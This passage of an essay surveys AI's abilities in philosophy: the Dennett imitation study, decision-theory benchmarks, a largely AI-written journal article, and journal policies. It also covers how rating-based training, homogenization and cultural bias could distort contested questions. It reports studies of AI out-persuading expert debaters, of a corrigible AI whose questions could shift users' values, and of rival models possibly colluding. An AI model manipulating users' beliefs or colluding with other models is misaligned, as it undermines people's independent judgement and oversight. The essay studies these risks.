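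A person or an AI must therefore decide which branches to explore. Dai thinks these decisions take a great deal of intuition and judgement, which AI may lack. Even people who have read the same part of the tree often draw different conclusions from it. If AI is also speeding up technology, people will face urgent questions about how to use that technology and will have no time to read. Dai expects many of them to let AI draw the conclusions. He thinks those who insist on drawing their own could easily get them wrong, even with AI's help.

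People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, but not always. To check that a chess move is the best one, a player may have to consider every other move, her opponent's possible replies to each, and her own replies to those, which is as hard as finding the best move. Philosophy may be like this, since a good argument has to survive every counterargument.

But people seldom get useful knowledge by searching a whole tree. A chess player can learn that a king and a rook beat a lone king without studying every position that could lead to that ending. Similarly, Lewis's proof about conditionals eliminated a whole family of theories at once, so philosophers didn't have to examine each one. AI would help a great deal if it found many more such results, which people could check and use to rule out branches. If it mostly added branches, people would have more reason to stop reading and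 just trust its conclusions.

### Problems that few people notice

Dai's present concerns go beyond problems that are hard to solve. In his June 2026 interview with Forethought, he and Moorhouse discussed "illegible problems", which are crucially important but which hardly anyone has noticed, and whether the wisdom of the most advanced AI systems will inevitably fall dangerously far behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

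One possible example comes from the exchange with Shah. A corrigible AI that isn't sure what its user wants should ask. But in a fast-changing world it might have to ask about many unfamiliar things, and its questions could change the user's values for the worse. Dai doesn't know what the AI should do then. A user who felt her AI was polite and always checked with her would see no reason to complain.

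Unnoticed philosophical problems in AI may be more dangerous because nobody complains about them. A developer has an obvious reason to delay releasing an AI system that keeps deleting customers' files, but no such reason to delay one that is subtly bad at moral reasoning if nobody has noticed. Wei Dai says many philosophical problems relevant to AI safety are not legible to most non-philosophers. He thinks solving them directly is very hard and probably not the best use of philosophers' time, and that philosophers could instead help AI researchers and people in power see them.

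In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post, Dai describes how he came to work on a subject that interested almost nobody else. He moved from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability theory, decision theory and finally metaphilosophy, each time because the previous subject rested on questions it couldn't answer. He estimates that 90–99% of the people who reached each subject didn't go on to the next. Over four steps, that leaves between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million. He had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk he could find, and nobody had mentioned the problem.

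Dai also describes four people he knows who had thought about metaphilosophy. One expects the first very capable AI to make it possible to copy human minds into computers, and would leave the philosophical questions to those copies. Another has an unpublished idea for making AI good at philosophy but is too busy to discuss it. The third keeps metaphilosophy in the back of their mind while doing other work. The fourth thinks it is important and neglected but considers themselves better suited to making AI do what its users intend. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that even people who took the problem seriously were neglecting it.

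Some people think metaphilosophy should wait. One critic called it "hopelessly broad", since anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it. The critic also doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, and argued that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality. The critic's advice to anyone who wants to become wiser was to build a company or an institution and learn from what goes wrong. The critic also expected humanity to die out soon without rapid progress on regulation and AI safety, and thought that work had to come first.

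Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified by building a company. The critic answered that building one had made them less confused about their own values, and that human motives are an empirical question. That is a fair answer about motives, but it is hard to see how running a company would show whether a crab can feel pain. Another reader pointed out that the work may be more urgent if there is no correct way to do philosophy. AI would then have no right answer to discover, so people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing it the task.

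The complaint about breadth is harder to dismiss, because someone who sets out to solve metaphilosophy has no obvious first task and no way to tell when they have finished. A later critic accepts that some people should work on it but wants them to choose much narrower questions. Otherwise, the critic fears, people could cite the lack of a solution to justify policies with serious downsides, such as pausing AI, without showing why the problem matters so much. A defender replies that narrowing the subject too early would commit people to the strategies they are supposed to be questioning, and that the world can spare at least one person to work on it full time. Both could accept narrower projects that still test a general claim about philosophy, such as checking whether training an AI to find errors in proofs also makes it better at finding errors in ethical arguments.

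### How much would mistakes cost?

Technology could outrun philosophy without much harm. An early critic of Dai tentatively held that philosophical errors would do only modest harm in total over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years as experienced by the minds living through them, which fast AI systems might experience in much less calendar time. The critic also thought, again tentatively, that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed things up. People had once argued that they must answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI, because building it would make their answers permanent. The critic rejected this argument and wanted to treat the quality of philosophical reasoning as a separate problem from keeping AI under control.

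Shah offered some historical support for optimism, saying that over the past few centuries, improvements in philosophy seem to have made the world better faster than new technology has damaged people's values. But he acknowledged that if technology had corrupted our ancestors' values, we would have inherited the corrupted values and would probably approve of them.

How much harm philosophical mistakes do depends mainly on whether people can correct them. The critic who asked about household robots also asked why bad philosophy from AI should worry us more than, say, economic policies that look good but turn out badly. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from bad economic policies, but nobody could recover from permanently adopting the wrong values. Most philosophical mistakes, however, are not permanent. A government that wrongly denied legal protection to AI systems could change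 the law ten years later, though that would not help any systems that had suffered in the meantime.

A century of modest harm is therefore plausible only if people avoid irreversible decisions during it. They might manage this without agreeing on the right values, if their institutions kept any one group from imposing its values on everyone else. In the Forethought interview, Dai and Moorhouse also discussed whether a good future needs philosophers to converge or only needs well-designed institutions. Such institutions would give philosophers more time, but their designers would first have to decide who counts as a member and which decisions nobody may make, which are also philosophical questions.

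### What evidence would favor each side?

The dispute about shared abilities is the easiest to test. Developers could train an AI system further on only mathematics and programming, then ask philosophers to grade essays it wrote before and after the training, without telling them which were which. If the essays improved about as much as the mathematics, that would support Williamson's side. If the mathematics improved greatly but the essays hardly improved, and this kept happening with new systems, that would support Dai's side.

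Philosophers' grades are an imperfect measure, because a grader may mark an essay down for reaching a strange conclusion. In its interview with Adelstein, Forethought raised the possibility that people would reject moral reasoning that seemed weird to them and lock in something mediocre. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by inserting errors into sound arguments and testing whether a system finds them. For example, they might make a philosophical argument use "free" in two senses, or make a proof divide by zero. They would know where the errors were without knowing whether the conclusions were true. A system that found the errors in proofs but kept missing those in philosophical arguments would be a clear example of the lag that Dai expects. Finding both kinds would be weaker evidence against him, because a system that is good at finding errors may still be bad at choosing premises.

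If companies start paying philosophers to improve their AI systems' reasoning because customers demand it or because projects stall without it, then a bottleneck does create an incentive to remove it. It would support Dai's view if companies paid only for answers that sounded thoughtful, or for work on questions where a mistake would cost them money.

Evidence about how much harm errors do would be harder to get in time to use it. A long run of philosophical mistakes that people noticed and reversed would support the early critic, while even a single mistake that nobody could reverse would support Dai, but by then it would be too late to act on the evidence.

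## What AI systems have done in philosophy so far

Researchers have been testing language models on philosophy since about 2022. Most of their tests measure how philosophical a text seems to its readers. Writing text that seems philosophical, telling good arguments from bad ones, and finding new arguments are different abilities, so success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others.

### Sounding like a philosopher

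The best-known experiment tested whether readers could distinguish a language model's answers from those of Daniel Dennett, who wrote about minds and free will in a distinctive voice. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser described it in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They further trained GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, on Dennett's writing, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking out the best. Readers saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's.

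Random guessing would have identified Dennett's answer 20% of the time. The 25 experts on his work identified it 51% of the time, far below the 80% the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51).

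The result was striking for such an early model, but it mainly showed that the model could imitate Dennett's style. Readers had to pick out Dennett's answer, whether or not it was the best one. They could therefore be fooled by a weak argument in his style, and would have ruled out a better one in someone else's. The answers were also short, so the model had little room to contradict itself.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). They took dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and had GPT-4o write its own advice on them. Americans who read both rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

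The word "perceived" in the title matters because the raters were members of the public. Good moral advice is sometimes unwelcome, so Appiah could have received lower ratings for advice that was right. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so chatbots ought to be rated well whatever the quality of their moral reasoning.

Philosophers seem harder to please, at least when they know that they are judging AI. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study in which Yibo Meng and three co-authors followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The scholars gave interviews about AI and rated philosophical answers without knowing their source. In the interviews, they moved from resisting AI to using it as a tool, and then to the more principled criticism that AI lacks understanding, a body and responsibility for what it produces.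 Yet in the blind ratings, they credited AI's answers with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers.

Weinberg wonders whether the scholars were partly just unfairly changing their standards. Meng and colleagues suggest more charitably that the study made the scholars think harder about which parts of philosophy are irreducibly human. But the scholars may not have contradicted themselves, because a passage can be original even if whatever produced it did not understand it. Blind ratings are also limited, because a rater can tell that an idea is new to her but not that it is original, and a language model has learned from far more philosophy than she has read.

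Gameblog's *Bac de philo 2026* (2026) reports that Valérie Bonnet, a teacher in France and vice-president of an association of philosophy teachers, marked essays by several models on questions in the style of the French school-leaving exam. She gave Claude and ChatGPT 11.5 out of 20 each, and Google's Gemini 9.5. On the question "Are we masters of our words?", she objected that mastery had been confused with total control. She also thought rhetoric sometimes replaced analysis. However, the testers had told the models to write like a serious but modest 18-year-old, so the middling marks may partly reflect how the models followed that instruction.

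### Judging arguments

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. None was convinced that language models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking, though some thought the models were useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic. Each interview lasted between half an hour and an hour, and anyone who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during it.

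The philosophers complained more about the models' manner than about their mistakes, calling the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". The models commented from a distance and waited for the next instruction, whereas a good colleague listens charitably to a half-formed idea and then pushes back. Ye and colleagues concluded that the models lacked initiative and a sense of self, by which they meant memory and consistent beliefs.

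Developers chose some of this manner when they trained their chatbots to be neutral and obliging. A model might therefore have politely surveyed both sides of an argument even when it could have found the flaw. The interviews couldn't show how often that happened, because they recorded philosophers' opinions and didn't count the flaws that the models found or missed.

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues did measure performance, in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). In Newcomb's problem, as we saw, the closed box contains a million dollars only if the predictor expected you to leave the thousand dollars beside it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about what you will get. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who also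 take the thousand get $11,000, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the choice that would bring about the best result. It therefore recommends taking both, because the million dollars is already there or not, and taking the thousand makes you $1,000 richer in either case.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and other companies on a data set of questions about decision theory. Some of the questions had an answer that all decision theorists would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a particular case, while others had answers that decision theorists disagree about. The models' views differed a good deal, but a model that favored one theory on one type of question tended to favor it on other types too. The models that did best on the questions with agreed answers leaned more towards evidential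 decision theory.

This resembles a small trial of Shulman's proposal to trust the systems that do best on verifiable questions. By that standard, the result is some evidence for evidential decision theory. But human philosophers lean the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more of them favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem than taking one.

The more capable models may be responding to a consideration that many philosophers miss. They may also have been trained on different writing, or their developers may have rewarded cooperative answers, which evidential decision theory often supports when an agent is dealing with a copy of itself. A correlation across models can't separate these explanations, because the strong models of 2024 differed from the weak ones in many other ways. A better test would track whether a single model moved towards evidential decision theory during training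 as its scores rose on the questions with agreed answers.

### Finding new arguments

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, describes the process in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. He supplied the thesis and narrowed the topic, and Claude wrote the drafts. He then edited some of the writing, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved each draft, much as what he calls a "heavy-handed supervisor" would with a PhD student.

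The journal knew about this in advance, and the acknowledgments mention Claude's role. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, adds that Goldstein included a report on how he worked with Claude, and that the publisher, Wiley, does not allow AI systems as authors. She describes the article as written entirely by Claude, but on Goldstein's own account that is an exaggeration.

Goldstein chose a claim worth defending and noticed when the defence went wrong. Claude produced a publishable defence under his expert supervision, which is impressive, but we can't conclude that it would have found the claim itself. The journal's editor-in-chief also described the publication as an experiment, so we can't treat the article's acceptance as if it had competed anonymously with human authors' work.

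Philosophers could see at once that Gettier's paper contained something new. If a model found an equally good counterexample without a hint from a philosopher, specialists would not need a rating scale to recognize it. The impossibility proofs that Claude wrote for Dickens fell well short of that standard.

Two philosophers, Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell, have organised a competition to gauge AI's philosophical abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *A Request from an AI*). Autonomous AI agents can enter, but a human has to give a real name and email address on the agent's behalf. In October 2026, an agent called "Clips" emailed Weinberg about this rule because it was having trouble entering an essay of about 2,300 words that it had generated. The competition should produce better evidence than a single article, provided the judges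 can find out how much human help each entry had.

Clay and Ontiveros, who urged philosophers in 2023 to build AI tools, are now building one. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype called Pensatura. It coordinates the AI tasks of looking up sources, developing arguments and examining objections, and saves the results so that later inquiries can challenge or extend them. It records each argument's premises and how they are supposed to support the conclusion, so that a critic can challenge either. It can check formal arguments with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. For now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

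Even a modest prototype has arrived long before 2100, the date they had given for tools of this kind, but the account of what it does comes from its developers. Lean can't show whether an argument's premises are true, though a detailed record would at least make it easier to find the premise that opponents disagree about.

Louis Vervoort is more optimistic about what models can already do. Laas discusses Vervoort's recent book in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, an Estonian radio commentary on automating philosophy. Vervoort concentrates on smaller questions, such as what causation is, rather than ones like the meaning of life. He thinks philosophers should first map the existing answers, then look for a coherent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. For example, an account of causation should fit with both science and the intuition that people are responsible for what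 they freely do. He believes language models already do the mapping very well and expects them to take over more and more of the theory-building.

Laas replies that philosophers have also created problems and new ways of seeing the world. He leaves open whether a model could do this in a way that was not already derivable from its training data, for example by starting a new school of philosophy. That standard may be too high, since most philosophers never start a school. A more realistic test is whether specialists change their minds because of an argument that a model came up with.

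### What philosophers use AI for

PhilLit, a research tool that Johannes Himmelreich of Syracuse University and Marco Meyer of the University of Hamburg introduced in February 2026, is also meant to map the existing answers. It uses AI to write reviews of the philosophical literature on a topic. General chatbots are hard to trust with this job because they sometimes cite odd or even imaginary sources. In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer (2026) argue that we should ask how AI can be used for particular philosophical tasks, and that it makes little sense to ask this about philosophy in general. Literature reviews are a sensible task to choose because a reader can check that a cited paper exists and that the review describes it accurately, and an expert can often see what the review has left out.

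Many philosophers who commented on PhilLit were less interested in whether it worked. Daily Nous' *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI* compares their discussion with ChatGPT's predictions about it. ChatGPT had predicted a debate about research methods. According to its own explanation of the error, many commenters instead treated the tool as a sign of larger threats, including domination by technology and a loss of meaning in intellectual life.

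Butterfill, a philosopher at Warwick, gives a more practical account in a set of lecture slides. He uses AI to search for new sources, find where a source discusses a topic, turn recorded talks into prose, and check his drafts against the works they cite. When a referee's comment baffles him, he uses a model to suggest several things the referee might have meant. He doesn't find AI useful for writing content or for summaries. He believes it will enable many philosophers to do much better research, and he warns colleagues that anyone who hasn't experimented with it in 2026 doesn't know what is possible. The best models are expensive, and the subscriptions he describes cost at least £720 a year.

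Butterfill complains that half of the philosophers he meets refuse to use AI and the other half want it to write their papers. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some help from AI. He ran a sample of 11,957 papers through MELD, an open-source program that scores a text by comparing it with examples of human and AI writing. He set the threshold so that the program wrongly flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, which he treated as human work because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

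False alarms at that rate would account for only about one percentage point of the 12%. In tests by MELD's developers, the program caught 99.7% of AI texts at the same rate of false alarms, but it may do worse with philosophy papers or with the newest models. Noichl also counted any text that had been through a language model, so a paper whose author asked a model to correct her English would count along with one that a model wrote entirely. We can therefore learn from the 12% how far AI writing has spread, but almost nothing about how much of the thinking AI has done.

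The same tools have caused trouble for journals. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees' reports were also AI-written. One reader replied to his Daily Nous post *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals*, "Chatbots are not my peers." Editors of leading journals plan to meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss a common response.

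David Strohmaier, who works on both philosophy and AI at Cambridge, agrees that many AI-generated papers are of dubious quality. In *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier 2026), he still expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, which would make philosophy depend much more on money for equipment, a change he welcomes.

### Does it matter who wrote it?

Other philosophers think handing the work to AI would defeat its purpose. In August 2026, Dan Kaufman started a long argument with *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports. He had noticed colleagues comparing philosophy to medicine, where nobody would care how researchers had found a cure for cancer as long as it worked. Kaufman says this comparison assumes philosophers are accumulating truths. In his view they never will, because they have disagreed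 for millennia about every significant subject. He thinks philosophy is more like literature, so it matters whose voice we are reading. He also doubts software can help anyone understand beauty or obligation, since it can't feel, see or care about anything.

David Wallace replied that Kaufman was looking only at the questions that remain. Philosophers once asked whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, and people have made enormous progress on both. Wallace then asked where the value of a good philosophy book, such as Dennett's *Elbow Room*, lies. If it is mostly in the process that led Dennett to write the book, AI can't do philosophy. If it is mostly in what the book does for readers, the question is whether AI can produce one as good. Wallace is sure that it can't at present and guesses, with little confidence, that it won't any time soon.

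Another commenter, Mitchell-Yellin, pointed out that the answer may differ for writers and readers. A philosopher may want to work out for herself why lying is wrong, and using AI would deprive her of that, while her readers may care only whether her argument is good. This explains why reasonable people give such different answers. It also limits Kaufman's argument, because someone who has to decide whether fishermen may boil crabs alive needs to know whether crabs feel pain, and the philosopher's voice hardly matters for that.

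A third commenter, Jimenez-Cordero, granted for the sake of argument that philosophers never settle which theory is true, but argued that they still find out which arguments fail and which objections each version of a theory has to answer. He called much of this work "combinatorial mapping" and expects AI to excel at it because there are so many combinations to try. His view fits Beebee's equilibrism, which holds that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views are coherent. AI might soon contribute a great deal to progress of that kind, but it might contribute very little to progress as Chalmers measures it, since we could map the positions better without learning which of them is correct.

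In the same discussion, a commenter using the name "Roger of Invisible America" argued that AI could change what philosophers notice, as libraries and logical notation do even though they understand nothing. Another reader put his comment through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which classified the whole text as AI-generated. Roger neither admitted nor denied this, but replied that the result, even if correct, would not make any sentence in the comment false or any inference invalid.

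Eric Schwitzgebel has explained why readers might care whether AI wrote a philosophy paper. As Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports, he argues that a human expert's authorship is evidence that a view is worth thinking about, and better evidence than a language model's. An expert who spends months on a paper has usually discarded several worse ideas first. Suppose that one in five papers by experts is worth reading carefully, but only one in fifty by AI. A reader who can't tell in advance which papers are good should start with the experts, although the best AI paper may be as good as any of theirs. The argument depends on the present quality of AI work and would fail if the two proportions became equal.

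Later in August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* decided to prohibit AI-authored content for a different reason. Its policy, reproduced in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, says that journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few other ways to identify talent. An editor could accept this reasoning and still think that Claude's article was good philosophy. Another leading journal, *Ethics*, had already announced that AI tools can't be authors or co-authors, as Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reports.

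In *Is it irresponsible for academics to refuse to use AI?*, the psychologist Paul Bloom says he thinks refusal could become irresponsible. He imagines that experts compare two versions of a paper, without knowing which is which, and prefer the one written with AI's help. He likens an author who refused that help to a scientist who deliberately chose the second-best statistical test. Some philosophers had answered a similar argument by comparing philosophy to a game, and one said that using AI would be like looking up the answer to the day's Wordle. Bloom replies that serious scholars sometimes have to give up the pleasure of working things out alone. His argument depends on the experts' comparison, though, and in philosophy the experts might well disagree about which version was better.

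### Mathematics, where people can check the answers

Mathematicians seldom have that problem, and AI has improved quickly at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* from the technology site QbitAI.

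The two scores are not quite comparable because the original set had 50 problems and the later one had 43, after Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026. The corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. Experts had made these mistakes, but they could find and correct them because the problems had definite answers. Philosophers could not correct a set of hard questions about free will in the same way, because they do not agree on the answers.

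Mathematicians have benefited too. Butterfill quotes Timothy Gowers, who used GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to prove a claim that might otherwise have taken him about an hour. Gowers wrote that mathematics seemed to have entered a "brief but enjoyable era" in which AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people. A year later, as Laas describes, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a new model that had reportedly solved a large number of open problems. Many came with proofs that Lean can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

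A mathematician who works in AI described one reason for this speed in the discussion on Leiter Reports. Developers give a model a task, let it try several times, grade the attempts, and adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat what worked in the best one. A program can grade mathematics and code automatically, so developers can do this an enormous number of times. For philosophy, they can use a second language model as the grader. As the mathematician understands it, this helps only a little, because models are about as good at judging informal writing as they are at producing it. If so, this weakens the case for proposals in which each generation of AI grades the next.

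Professional philosophy also has no list of open questions that everyone treats as important, according to a philosopher who moved to political theory, writing in Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026). When a question seems important for a while, people often decide later that it was a fashion. If a company released 722 philosophy papers, readers would therefore have to decide both whether each argument worked and whether its question had been worth asking.

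This makes it hard even to say how fast AI is improving at philosophy. Himmelreich and Meyer cite a common measure of AI progress, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. In the year to early 2026, it rose from 56 minutes to about six and a half hours. But the tasks came from software development, and Himmelreich and Meyer say nobody knows how much AI improved at the tasks of philosophy. The effect of AI was easier to see in chess. Butterfill quotes the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who says that when new chess programs appeared in 2019, you could see which players had learned from them. Those players won more games, but philosophy has no equivalent of winning that would show who had learned from AI.

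Research on AI itself falls somewhere in between, because a program can check only some parts of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Repeating one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome.

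Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, the results fit the view that AI is further ahead at work that a program can check than at work that takes an expert's judgement. Philosophers could run a similar test by giving an agent the question from an accepted but unpublished paper. The paper's author would then judge the agent's answer alongside some by human philosophers, without knowing which was which. Philosophy involves hardly any engineering, so nearly all of the agent's work would have to pass the kind of judgement that it failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

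## How AI could distort work on contested questions

A program can reject an invalid proof, but noticing a mistake in an argument about free will takes judgement, which AI can also influence. Philosophers might come to agree more, or feel that they understand more, without getting any closer to the truth.

### Answers that people find acceptable

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings. Raters who can't check an answer often judge it by how reasonable its conclusion sounds, so they can give a correct answer a low rating because its conclusion is unusual.

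Imagine a company in London in 1800 that trains a language model on everything in print and hires respectable readers to rate its answers. Someone asks the model whether the law should punish sex between men, which was then punishable by death in England. Jeremy Bentham had argued in about 1785 that it should not, but his essay wasn't published until 1978, so the model would have to work out the argument for itself.

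Suppose a model defends Bentham's conclusion in 10% of its attempts. Its developers repeatedly take two attempts, keep the one a rater prefers, and train the model to answer like the ones they kept. When the two attempts disagree, raters choose the conventional answer four times out of five. Bentham's conclusion then falls from 10% of the model's answers to about 5% after one round of training, 2% after two, and less than 1% after three. Hardly any users will see it, even though nobody set out to censor it.

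Today's raters are probably wrong about something too. Bentham's Bulldog quotes Evan Williams, who doubts that any earlier society avoided systematic discrimination, unnecessary wars and torture, and adds that it would be very suspicious if ours were the first not to go badly wrong. He compares locking in our present values to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society.

Even if an unusual conclusion survives training, readers may ignore it. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have already made the moral changes they minded least, so the corrections left for AI to suggest will tend to be unwelcome. He thinks most people would go on ignoring the suffering of wild animals, for example, even if a superintelligent AI told them it was enormously important. One reader of his other essay predicted that such an AI will say there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers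 like him will be the ones who refuse to believe it.

There is little direct evidence that ratings have removed correct philosophical conclusions from real models, partly because finding it would require knowing which conclusions were correct. In The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar*, a bioethicist doubts that AI would have been innovative enough to question whether deafness is a disability. That is only an opinion, but the example is good because the first people to ask this question challenged a classification that most raters would have accepted.

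The obvious remedy, which Bentham's Bulldog proposes, is to have raters grade the reasoning and not the conclusion. He makes an exception for conclusions so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed, such as that the Earth is flat. The exception is sensible, but raters in 1800 would have put Jeremy Bentham's conclusions in that category. Before people hand major decisions to AI, he would also like it to hold some moral views that people don't, and he suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better at philosophy than the best humans. But the philosophers might rate an AI lower because it held such views.

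Developers could measure this distortion using questions whose correct answers seem wrong to most people. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host always opens another door with no car behind it, then offers you the chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people insist that it makes no difference. Developers could ask raters who don't know the answers to grade a model on many such puzzles, then compare its accuracy before and after training on their grades. If the model got worse on these puzzles but not on others, the training would probably also have made it avoid unpopular moral conclusions, including any correct ones.

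### Many people with the same few advisers

If philosophers all ask the same AI model for a second opinion, where they might once have asked different colleagues, their views may all move towards the model's. Suppose that their confidence in physicalism varies widely, and that each conversation moves each of them a fifth of the way towards the model's level of confidence. After five conversations, their views would be only about a third as spread out as before (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Bourget and Chalmers would find more agreement in their next survey of philosophers, although nobody had discovered anything.

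Experiments on writing suggest that something like this can happen. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, but those stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to use the tool, even though it made the collection less varied.

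Using several models may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In nearly all the answers, time was a river or, less often, a weaver.

This is a problem for one of the safeguards that Bentham's Bulldog suggests. He would let governments require the leading AI models of rival companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to agree on a plan before the models are given power, and have investigators check that they weren't colluding. The rule would make it harder for one company to impose its own values. But 25 models can all describe time as a river without colluding, and they could share a moral mistake in the same way.

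Metaphors and stories are not philosophical positions, and less variety isn't always bad. If everyone gives up a theory because of one good objection, their views rightly become more alike. Someone who would otherwise talk only to like-minded colleagues might also hear more views from a model.

To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could give philosophers a question few of them had thought about and randomly assign them to three groups. One would work without AI, another would use a model instructed to favor one answer, and the third would use the same model instructed to favor the opposite answer. If views within each AI group converged but the two groups moved apart, the instructions would explain the agreement better than the arguments would.

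### What the models have read

Language models are trained on far more English than Tibetan or Yoruba. A model asked whether a self lasts through a person's life may begin with Descartes, Locke and Hume and mention Buddhist philosophers near the end. The user then gets a list of options for a question framed by European philosophers, with Buddhist views added as a minor point. She may not notice this, because every sentence in the answer could be true.

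Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha measured a related effect in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, and gave some of them suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. The study looked at everyday writing, but if a model can change how people describe their own culture, it could plausibly change how they describe an unfamiliar philosophical position.

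A large literature can mislead a model about the best-represented tradition too. Philosophers write mostly about what they dispute, as Frances pointed out, so a model that learned their beliefs from their papers might overestimate how much they disagree. It might also learn to imitate the usual exchange of arguments without finding anything new. According to AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, simulated debates between language models were extremely stereotypical. The essay recommends using AI to help people find their way around a subject instead of having it philosophize for them.

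A defender can reply that every philosopher has this bias. Few teachers of philosophy of mind in Ohio have read much Nāgārjuna, the Indian Buddhist philosopher who argued that nothing has an independent nature, but a large model has probably learned from translations of his work and commentaries on it. This reply is strong if the user thinks to ask about him, but weaker if she asks a general question and accepts the standard answer.

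Researchers could test for the bias by rewriting one of Nāgārjuna's arguments in the vocabulary of a modern analytic paper and removing his name. If a model rated the disguised version much higher than a faithful translation, it would be responding to the style. They could also ask a model the same question in several languages, or train copies of a small model on different mixtures of texts. If the copies reached different conclusions and none could give an argument that was new to the others, the conclusions would mostly reflect the training texts.

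### Agreement by persuasion

A model can be convincing without being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

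Compared with the control group, members of the public moved people 4.7 points towards the proposal, professional canvassers moved them 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research on them. Most of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost by 4.1 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

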